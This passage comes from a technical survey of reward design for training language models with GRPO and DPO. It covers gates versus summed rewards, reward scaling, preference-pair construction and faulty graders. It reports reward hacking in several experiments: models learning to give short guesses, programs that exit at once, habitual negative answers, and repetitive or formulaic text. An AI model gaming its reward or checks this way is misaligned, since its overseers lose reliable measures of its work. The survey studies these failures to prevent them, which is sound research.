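|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0%, 479 tokens | 7.6%, 497 tokens |
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 tokens | 63.4%, 310 tokens |
| Equal sum | 13.8%, 9 tokens | 22.0%, 9 tokens |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2%, 40 tokens | 21.3%, 9 tokens |
| Both required | 14.2%, 9 tokens | 21.9%, 9 tokens |
| Correctness gate | 45.3%, 220 tokens | 58.1%, 175 tokens |

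With either sum, the models mostly learned to guess an answer and show no working. Requiring solutions to be both correct and short also failed. Multiplying two pass-or-fail scores imposes the same requirement, since the product is 1 only when both pass. A long correct solution then gets no more reward than a wrong one, and a short guess becomes the easiest way to get any reward.

The correctness gate gave a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. Training with this reward shortened answers by 33 and 44 percent and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, compared with training on correctness alone.

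The results were similar for programming. In one experiment, the second reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. When the two rewards were added with equal weight, the smaller model learned to write programs that exit at once, and its success rate fell from 17.6 percent to zero. With the gate, the success rate reached 33.5 percent, about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

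Li, Woo and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an answer can satisfy both checks, and $\rho$ the chance that a careful solution is correct when it cannot be short. A short guess always earns the brevity point and is correct with probability $\eta$, so its average reward is $1 + \eta$. A careful solution averages $2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$. The guess is ahead by

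$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

which is positive unless one of the two chances is 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the careful solution is correct 91 percent of the time and the guess 10 percent, yet the guess earns 1.10 and the careful solution 1.01. They prove that an idealised GRPO, which follows the average update exactly, ends up producing only guesses. This happens even if the model starts with nine careful solutions for every guess. The gate reverses the order, giving the careful solution 0.505 on average and the guess 0.1.

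GRPO can cancel the effect of a small weight on the easy term because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. On a hard problem, all eight answers in a group may be wrong while two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the two short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. After the division, the short answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the weight were 1.

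In another experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded any negative number as a final answer, although only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. At every weight they tried for this reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, the smaller model came to give negative answers almost every time. Lower weights only delayed this. The larger model avoided it at a weight of 0.1 and solved 61.6 percent of problems, so a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another.

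A gate can fail if too few answers pass it. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that stopped exploiting its behavioural rewards once those rewards depended on correctness. The correctness score gave partial credit, so answers often passed the gate. If only 1 answer in 100 passes, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no passing answer, and the model learns nothing from them. The guide recommends partial credit, easier problems at first, or training on worked examples before adding the gate.

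It may also be unclear which check should be the gate. Li, Woo and colleagues trained a separate model on each reward for 300 steps and picked the reward that moved the model least from its starting point. The easy rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as correctness did, so they picked correctness every time. A flawed check could still pass this test if exploiting it took only a small change in behaviour.

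### How scale and correlation affect a sum

The weights in a summed reward are a poor guide to which check most affects training. In GRPO, a check affects training only if its score varies among the answers to the same prompt. Suppose that for one prompt, the rule scores range from 0.9 to 1.0 and the quality scores from 0.2 to 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule check can change the total by 0.08 and the quality check by 0.14, so the quality check has more influence despite its smaller weight.

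The correlation between the terms matters as well. The variance of the sum is

$$w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\sigma_{12}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two scores and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. If one score tends to rise as the other falls, the covariance is negative and the totals can be almost equal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that dividing by such a small standard deviation amplifies noise. For example, four answers with totals of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 have advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. A difference of 0.01, which may be a grading error, then has as much effect as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

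*GDPO* (2026) addresses a related loss of information. Standard GRPO gives two answers the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer passed one check in the first case and two in the second. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so the signal is twice as strong in the second case.

Putting the terms on an equal scale does not give the important one priority. When Li, Woo and colleagues tested a similar method that normalises each reward separately, the smaller model again shortened its answers to 9 tokens and solved only 15.1 percent of problems. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, describes the same risk for safety. If safety is one of five normalised terms, an agent that scores 8 on its goal and commits a safety violation can rank above a safe agent that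 scores 5.

### Pass-or-fail and graded scores

Each check can return a pass or fail, or a score on a scale. A pass-or-fail check leaves less room for exploitation, because an answer gains nothing by looking slightly better. Wang and Xiong also argue that a judging model makes fewer mistakes when it only has to decide whether an answer satisfies a rule. However, pass-or-fail checks give a weaker signal, because answers within a group tie more often. Graded scores reward partial progress, but they also reward any trick that raises the score a little.

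The choice affects which formula works. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted shorter answers without a loss of quality. They multiplied the task reward $R$ by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, one twice as long gets 0.60, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length. When $R$ is 0 or 1, the formula is equivalent to a gate that applies a length penalty only to correct answers.

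With graded rewards from a reward model, Li, Lou and colleagues found that the gate gave a lower task reward than training with no length control at every threshold they tried. The product matched the reward of ordinary training because it scales the length penalty in proportion to quality. In chat training, ordinary GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. With the product, the model scored 92.8 and its answers stayed about the same length.

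This product avoids the failure of the "both required" rule because its length factor never reaches zero. But if every answer in a group is correct, the longer ones still get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is, so Li, Lou and colleagues left such groups out of training.

A graded score may also need an upper limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward, which replaces a reward model's raw score $r$ with

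$$\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer beats the reference. Raising the lead from 0 to 3 adds 0.45 to the reward, but going from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05, so the model gains little by pushing the raw score to extremes.

The test of Preference As Reward used a 2-billion-parameter model and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older online method that GRPO simplifies. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores beat its starting version in only 0.1 percent of comparisons, after adjusting for length, while the model trained with Preference As Reward won 70.8 percent. But the best checkpoints from the two runs were almost equal, at 70.5 and 69.4 percent. The method prevented a late collapse but did not produce a better model,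 so stopping the ordinary run in time would have worked about as well.

Fu and colleagues did not combine several rewards, but this kind of limit would also stop one term of a sum from growing until it outweighs the rest. Their results may not apply to GRPO, which showed no reward hacking in their tests even with raw scores.

### Adding learned preferences to rule checks

Rule checks and reward models have different blind spots, which makes them natural partners. Pyatkin and colleagues combined the constraint score $V$ with a reward model's score $S$:

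$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer must satisfy at least one constraint to earn the bonus, but a high reward model score can still outweigh a missed constraint. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a high-scoring answer that meets one of two constraints earns 2, while a low-scoring answer that meets both earns 1.5.

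The results for an 8-billion-parameter model show the downside of this compromise. IFEval and IFBench test whether the model follows constraints, and IFBench uses types of constraints that the model did not see in training. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
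| Constraint checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the loss in quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The runs also differed in the number of answers sampled per prompt, so the reward may not explain all of the difference in results.

AutoRule, Wang and Xiong's method, adds a rule-based score to a reward model's score without a gate. A reasoning model explains why the preferred answer is better in each of 256 preference pairs, turns its explanations into rules, and merges duplicates, which leaves 1 to 2 percent of the rules. Wang and Xiong multiply the fraction of satisfied rules by 10 to put it on a similar scale to the reward model's score.

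The model trained with the rules won 21.6 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.8 percent for the best model trained without them. The rules may not account for the whole gain. The checking model also had to confirm that each answer was concise, and versions without the conciseness requirement, the rescaling, or both won only 14.5 to 16.5 percent.

In longer training, over two passes through the data, ordinary GRPO began to lose quality after step 52, while AutoRule did not. A version of GRPO with settings tuned to limit length also stayed stable on prompts like those in training, but it scored about 5 points lower than AutoRule on AlpacaEval. These tests used only 128 prompts each. A plain sum may have worked here because no easy type of answer satisfies most of the rules, whereas a 9-token guess can earn a brevity reward.

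### Whether more terms make a reward safer

Adding a term to the reward can remove one way to get a high score and create another. Yoon and colleagues wanted to stop models from meeting constraints while ignoring the request. They added a bonus for answers to which the reference model assigns a high probability given the request alone, reasoning that an answer that ignores the request would have a low probability. An answer could earn the bonus only if it met at least one constraint.

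The bonus made quality worse. Repetitive text is predictable and so has a high likelihood, and the model learned to write long, repetitive answers. Yoon and colleagues then limited the bonus to a range of likelihoods. The lower limit is the likelihood of an answer the original model wrote with the constraints, and the upper limit is that of an answer it wrote without them. An answer below the range loses the bonus, and an answer above it gets a total reward of zero. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

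| Reward | Prompts with constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| With upper limit only | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| With lower limit only | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| With both limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Only the version with both limits improved constraint following without reducing quality, and its gain on constraints was about a third of what the checks alone produced. Each limit addresses a different exploit, and the bonus created the need for the upper one.

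A developer who cannot predict the exploits can add terms as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then write one new penalty. A second model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

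$$r = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties that the answer triggers. The system drops a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it any more.

Tests of Dynalize covered counselling conversations and short stories, and used outside benchmarks that never served as rewards. When the reward model supplied the only reward, about 60 percent of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

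| Task and reward | Reward model's score, late in training | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties improved both the best and the late checkpoints, even though the reward model scored the resulting answers lower. Some common habits persisted at low rates. Because the penalties are summed with the reward model's score, a habit that raises that score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward.

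Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the habits they had found. When they trained a new model against the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. Dynalize can respond to new exploits during training, but only after they have appeared in the model's answers and earned some reward.

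## Turning scores into preference pairs

DPO uses a grader's scores only to decide which answers enter the training file and whether they are preferred or rejected in a pair. Developers with the same answers and the same grader can therefore get very different training data by using different rules to form pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two ranking rules produced sets of pairs that overlapped by only 15 percent. The two trained models performed about equally well, but this is not guaranteed, because DPO also learns from the rejected answer, and a rule that reliably finds the best answer can still build poor pairs.

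### The basic procedure

Most pipelines follow four steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt, usually from the model that will be trained.
2. Score every answer, for example by parsing it or by running it as a database query.
3. Pick a chosen answer and a lower-scoring rejected one.
4. Discard the prompt if all the scores agree.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical version with $K = 4$ and a judging model as the grader. The highest-scoring answer is chosen and the lowest-scoring one is rejected. If several answers tie, the developers draw one chosen answer from the top group and up to two rejected answers from the bottom group. They drop any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model does not learn to produce answers of a certain length.

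A pass-or-fail grader produces many ties, so developers often pair a random accepted answer with a random rejected one, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. *Q-Reflector* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from before-and-after screenshots. Five samples for each of 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs. The grader checked only the final verdict, so a chosen response could reach the right verdict through a wrong explanation, which training would also reinforce.

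The last step removes the easiest and hardest prompts. *CoME* (2026), which trains an agent to operate mobile phones, keeps them. If every sample is correct, the developers rank the samples by the quality of their reasoning. If every sample is wrong, they use a reference solution as the chosen answer.

If an agent makes one mistake in a ten-step task, rejecting the whole attempt also lowers the probability of the nine good steps. *What Broke &amp; Why* instead recommends finding two attempts that reached the same state of a web page and then diverged. The chosen answer is the action that passed the check at that point, and the rejected answer is the one that failed.

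### Which answers to pair

Comparing all $K$ answers with each other gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 10 pairs for five answers. This uses every score but includes many pairs with close scores, and later filtering can make some comparisons much more common than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how such an imbalance can cause harm, using three answers worth 1, 2 and 0. Its toy model has one adjustable parameter, so raising the probability of the first answer lowers that of the second, and vice versa. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward from 1 to 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and 5 of each other pair, the average fell to 0.90 and the best answer became the least likely. A language model has far more parameters, so its comparisons need not conflict so directly.

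Pairing the best answer with the worst gives the clearest contrast, but it works less well when $K$ is large. Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) by sampling up to 400 answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. For one Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.2 percent with 5 samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

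To find a better rule, the researchers drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These answers form 21 possible pairs, and they trained four models on each pair type. The table gives the win rates when the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one.

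| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| No preference training | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |

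Rejecting the answer near $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best for all four models, but other choices sometimes came close. For the Llama models, rejecting an answer near $\mu - \sigma$ did almost as well, and for Mistral instruct, even rejecting the lowest-scoring answer came within a point. For the chosen answer, the maximum and $\mu + 2\sigma$ gave similar results.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem with using the lowest-scoring answer to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests that the answers in each pair were too easy to tell apart. They also argue that the loss saturates as the gap between the grader's scores widens. This argument is weaker because the DPO loss does not include those scores.

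Estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ takes many samples, so the researchers suggest rejecting the worst of five random answers and choosing the best of all $K$. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, which is closer to $\mu - \sigma$ than to $\mu - 2\sigma$. With this shortcut, all four models still improved as $K$ grew, though one did slightly worse with 200 samples than with 100. The gains are modest for the amount of sampling. With 400 samples, pairing the best answer with the one near $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave Llama instruct a win rate of 49.1 percent, about 4 points more than the ordinary method of pairing the best and worst of five.

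The $\mu - 2\sigma$ rule needs graded scores, and a pass-or-fail grader gives only two values. For mathematics, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, look for rejected answers that are nearly right. Their program scores six types of error, including missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer. It selects solutions that the model gave with high confidence and that are close to the correct one but have flawed reasoning. They report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most on problems of this kind. A grader is most likely to misjudge near misses, so this approach depends on an accurate grader.

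Ranking answers only against each other can select a poor answer if the rest are worse. Many pipelines therefore require a minimum score gap, but a wide gap does not guarantee that the chosen answer is good. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), on summaries of patient records, sets a separate condition for each summary in a pair. The chosen summary must stay below a limit on doubtful claims, and the rejected one must contain at least one claim that the verifier marks as unsupported. A model could meet these conditions by saying less, so the developers accepted a trained model only if its summaries were at least 95 percent as long as the original model's and contained at most 0.5 fewer claims on average.

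### Where the answers come from

Sampling from the model being trained puts its own mistakes among the rejected answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that DPO does not change the probability of an answer that never appears in a pair. In a real model, similar answers share parameters, so training on one also affects others. Kim and colleagues saw the probability of an answer rise when they trained on a similar chosen answer. With many pairs, these side effects could even lower the probability of the chosen answers.

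Using fixed text as the rejected answer takes less compute because it requires no sampling. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used an empty string as the rejected answer to each mathematics problem. The model can't learn from such a pair which mistakes to avoid, because any answer is better than none. DPO with these and other fixed rejected answers also made the model's confidence less predictive of whether it was right.

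Making the rejected answer by corrupting a good one gives more control over how the two differ. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to extract related clauses from documents, uses rejected answers that omit an item, add a false one or replace a correct item with a wrong one. Replacements are the most common because they leave the number of items unchanged, so the model cannot learn the preference from length. The developers drop an example if they cannot produce a valid rejected answer.

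Chosen answers can also come from another source, such as a stronger model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the quality of chosen answers affects the result more than the quality of rejected ones, which favours this approach. But *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO learns little from a chosen answer that the reference model would almost never write. A small rise in that answer's probability can produce a very large implicit reward, and the pair then adds little to the training signal, as if the model had already learned it. This can happen only after training has begun, since every implicit reward starts at zero.

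### How a faulty grader affects the pairs

Suppose that 30 percent of answers are right, and that a pass-or-fail grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 15 percent of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 255 right ones and 70 wrong ones, and it rejects 45 right ones and 630 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is 255/325, or 78.46 percent. The share of rejected answers that are wrong is 630/675, or 93.33 percent. If each pair combines a random accepted answer with a random rejected one, multiplying these shares gives four kinds of pair:

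| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.7846 × 0.9333 | 73.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2154 × 0.9333 | 20.1% |
| Right | Right | 0.7846 × 0.0667 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2154 × 0.0667 | 1.4% |

Only 1.4 percent of the pairs rank a wrong answer above a correct one, but this figure understates the problems in the data. Another 20 percent compare two wrong answers, and these usually matter more. Since neither answer is correct, the model learns from these pairs to favor whatever feature made the grader accept one answer.

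Random false positives partly cancel out here too. But suppose that every wrong answer the grader accepts contains a certain phrase, and no other answer does. The phrase then appears in 21.5 percent of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, so it perfectly predicts the label wherever it appears. The model can learn to use the phrase much more easily than it can get better at mathematics. Pairs in which both answers are right teach the model to avoid whatever causes false rejections, such as an unusual format, but this usually does less harm.

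The proportions depend heavily on the difficulty of the prompt. The table uses the same grader error rates throughout.

| Right answers | Right over wrong | Two wrong | Two right | Wrong over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6% | 68.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 73.2% | 20.1% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 58.3% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 1.1% |

Discarding prompts on which all scores agree does not remove this problem. If the model never solves a prompt, a perfect grader rejects every sample and the prompt yields no pair. But if the grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one is 41 percent with five samples and 81 percent with 16. Every pair from such a prompt compares two wrong answers. Sampling more often on hard prompts to get more data can therefore fill the dataset with pairs created by grading errors.

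Picking the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that earns the top score whatever else the answer says. A set of five samples will include such an answer 0.5 percent of the time, while a set of 200 will include one 18 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues note that their method assumes a strong reward model.

### Learning from two weak answers

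A pair of wrong answers is not always harmful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two weak answers. The chosen answer need not be better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

Geng and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with no judge to check them. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model's answer was not always better, but GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5 percent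 of the time.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$ be this similarity for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the model that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies the rejected labels. The student can improve if

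$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the errors in the training signal line up with the student's own errors. For example, with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$, both teachers are weaker than the student, but it can still improve if $s$ is below 0.09. Unrelated errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, so $s$ is usually small. A grader that favours one of the model's existing faults makes $s$ larger.

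In another of their experiments, DPO strongly amplified a simple feature. A model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer learned to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Afterwards it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Ordinary training on the three-heading answers alone reduced the average to 4.4. A grader that slightly favours some surface feature could have a similar effect.

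Training the student to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32-billion or 14-billion one made it worse, even though the preferred answers were better. Geng and colleagues suggest that both answers in each pair were much better than the student's own, so training against the rejected one made good behaviour less likely.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the gap in ability between the models that write the answers from the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair. To study the gap in ability, they kept the same weak model for the rejected answers and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. The trained model's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its scores in science and programming rose.

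To compare the two solutions in each pair, a judging model rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning, such as whether each step followed from the previous one. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in one of these ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On hard mathematics problems, the results differed by at most 0.65 points.

Lee and colleagues also sampled solutions from one model and paired them in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1 percent before training to 73.0 percent when right answers were preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9 percent when both answers were wrong. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones gave a small gain. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. If reversing the labels still helps, though, some of the gain may have nothing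 to do with which answer is better. But when Geng and colleagues reversed their labels, average performance fell by 0.7 points.

A more direct challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model always writes the chosen answers and another always writes the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes them predicts the label. For a feature that appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the accuracy of guessing the label from that feature alone is

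$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

More data from the same two models does not reduce this accuracy. In one data set, the chosen answer was longer in 82 percent of pairs. In another, lengths barely differed, but a simple classifier could still separate chosen from rejected answers fairly well by their formatting.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on judge-ranked data from many models, and its average benchmark score rose by 4.80 points. With data from a single pair of models, the average change was −0.14. Data from nine models without a judge worked better than single-pair data for three of the four trained models, but not as well as the judged data. The researchers did not remove the style differences to see whether performance recovered, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect. It is also unclear why a similar method worked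 so much better for Geng and colleagues.

The formula can also help check a grader's pairs. When one model writes all the answers, differences in authorship cannot predict the label. Any feature that is much more common on one side of the pairs must be related to the grader's verdict, either because it accompanies good answers or because the grader wrongly favours it. For the phrase in the faulty-grader example, the accuracy is 61 percent over all pairs and 100 percent over pairs of two wrong answers. Developers can measure such features before training and read some of the pairs whose answers differ in them.

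### Using pairs to stop repetition

A feature that predicts the label can also be the one developers want to change. For example, *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to stop models that transcribe page images from repeating the same text until they reach the output limit.

The developers collected five transcriptions of each of 23,726 documents: four from different models and one reference version. A judging model scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 for completeness, accuracy, formatting and the required file structure. The developers then paired each document's transcriptions in every possible combination, which produced 237,260 pairs, and filtered these down to 49,170. Wherever possible, they kept repetitive outputs as rejected answers.

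The test set had 496 pages. A separate program detected repetition, and the transcription score measured similarity to reference texts, so neither result relied on the judging model that had labelled the pairs.

| Model | Repetitive pages before DPO | After DPO | Transcription score before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
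| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| gemma-3-4b | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

Repetition fell in all five models, though most of the counts are small. Transcription quality stayed about the same or improved slightly in four of them, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B became less accurate, which the count of repetitive pages alone would not have shown.

### Scoring answers by how much they help a parser

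A grader can also score an output by its effect on another task. *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2025) uses a parser that identifies which earlier message a chat message responds to and how the two are related. A message such as "sorry" can be ambiguous, so Fan, Li and Zhu trained a second model to rewrite unclear messages before parsing.

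For each message, they sampled five rewrites and measured how likely the parser was to give the correct, human-annotated relation $y$:

$$e_j = \log p(y \mid \text{dialogue},\, u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the rewritten message. They calculated the same score for the original message. A chosen rewrite had to score higher than the original, and a rejected one had to score lower. If all five rewrites scored higher, or all five scored lower, they discarded the example. Comparing with the original ensures the chosen rewrite helps the parser and is not just the least harmful of five.

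Fan and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to take account of the gap $g$ between the two scores. If $f$ is the chosen rewrite's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss for a pair is

$$-\sigma(kg)\log\sigma(f) - \big(1 - \sigma(kg)\big)\log\sigma(-f)$$

where $k$ is a constant. When $g$ is close to zero, the loss gives the two possible orders almost equal weight and the pair teaches almost no preference. The loss is lowest at $f = kg$, so a larger gap in the scores leads to a larger preference. Ordinary DPO has no such limit.

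On chat messages from an online game, the parser's $F_1$ score for finding the correct message and relation was 63.2 without rewriting, 65.5 with rewriting, and 69.0 with rewriting after preference training. Before preference training, rewriting turned 6.2 percent of the parser's correct predictions into errors. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 3.4 percent, and the weighted loss reduced it to 1.6 percent.

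When people compared the rewrites with the original messages, the share they judged clearer also rose, from 70.1 to 74.3 percent, and the share they judged less clear fell from 14.7 to 11.3 percent. The parser was a suitable grader because the goal was to help it find relations that people had already annotated. A rewrite had to lead the parser to the correct relation to score well, so being easy to parse was not enough.

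## Keeping only pairs with a large score gap

When a grader gives two answers nearly the same score, its ranking of them may be little better than a guess. Many developers therefore discard close pairs before training. They keep a pair only if its reward gap, the grader's score $s$ for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, is at least a threshold $\delta$:

$$s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) \ge \delta$$

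*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe a language model's internal states in words, uses this filter. The developers sampled eight candidates per input, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and dropped the input if the gap was below 0.2.

Because the better of two answers can still be bad, some developers add a second filter, a minimum score for the chosen answer. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, applied both filters when they trained a small add-on that makes an existing model safer. A safer model wrote every chosen answer, and the existing model wrote every rejected one. With $S$ as an answer's risk score, where lower is safer, and $c$ as the highest acceptable risk, they kept a pair if

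$$|S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad S(y_w) < c$$

The safer model's answer is occasionally the riskier one. Because the filter uses the absolute value of the gap, such a pair can pass both conditions with its labels reversed if $c$ is larger than $\delta$. Using the signed gap avoids this.

Cardoso and colleagues scored transcriptions from 0 to 1,000 and required a gap of at least 200 in pairs where at least one answer scored 900 or more. They set no upper limit on the gap. A minimum score can also exclude useful pairs, since work on delta learning shows that a model can improve from pairs of weak answers.

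### What the filter does to random error

Suppose the true difference in quality between two answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Suppose also that the grader's score gap is this difference plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A deterministic grader makes the same error every time it scores the same pair, but the error varies unpredictably across pairs.

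Given an observed gap $\Delta$, the true difference is again normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

A pair is inverted if the rejected answer is really the better one, which means that the true difference is below zero. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the probability of this:

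$$P(\text{inverted} \mid \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\,\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table uses $\tau = \sigma = 0.1$ and two random answers per prompt.

| Threshold $\delta$ | Pairs kept | Inverted, at a gap of exactly $\delta$ | Inverted, among all kept pairs |
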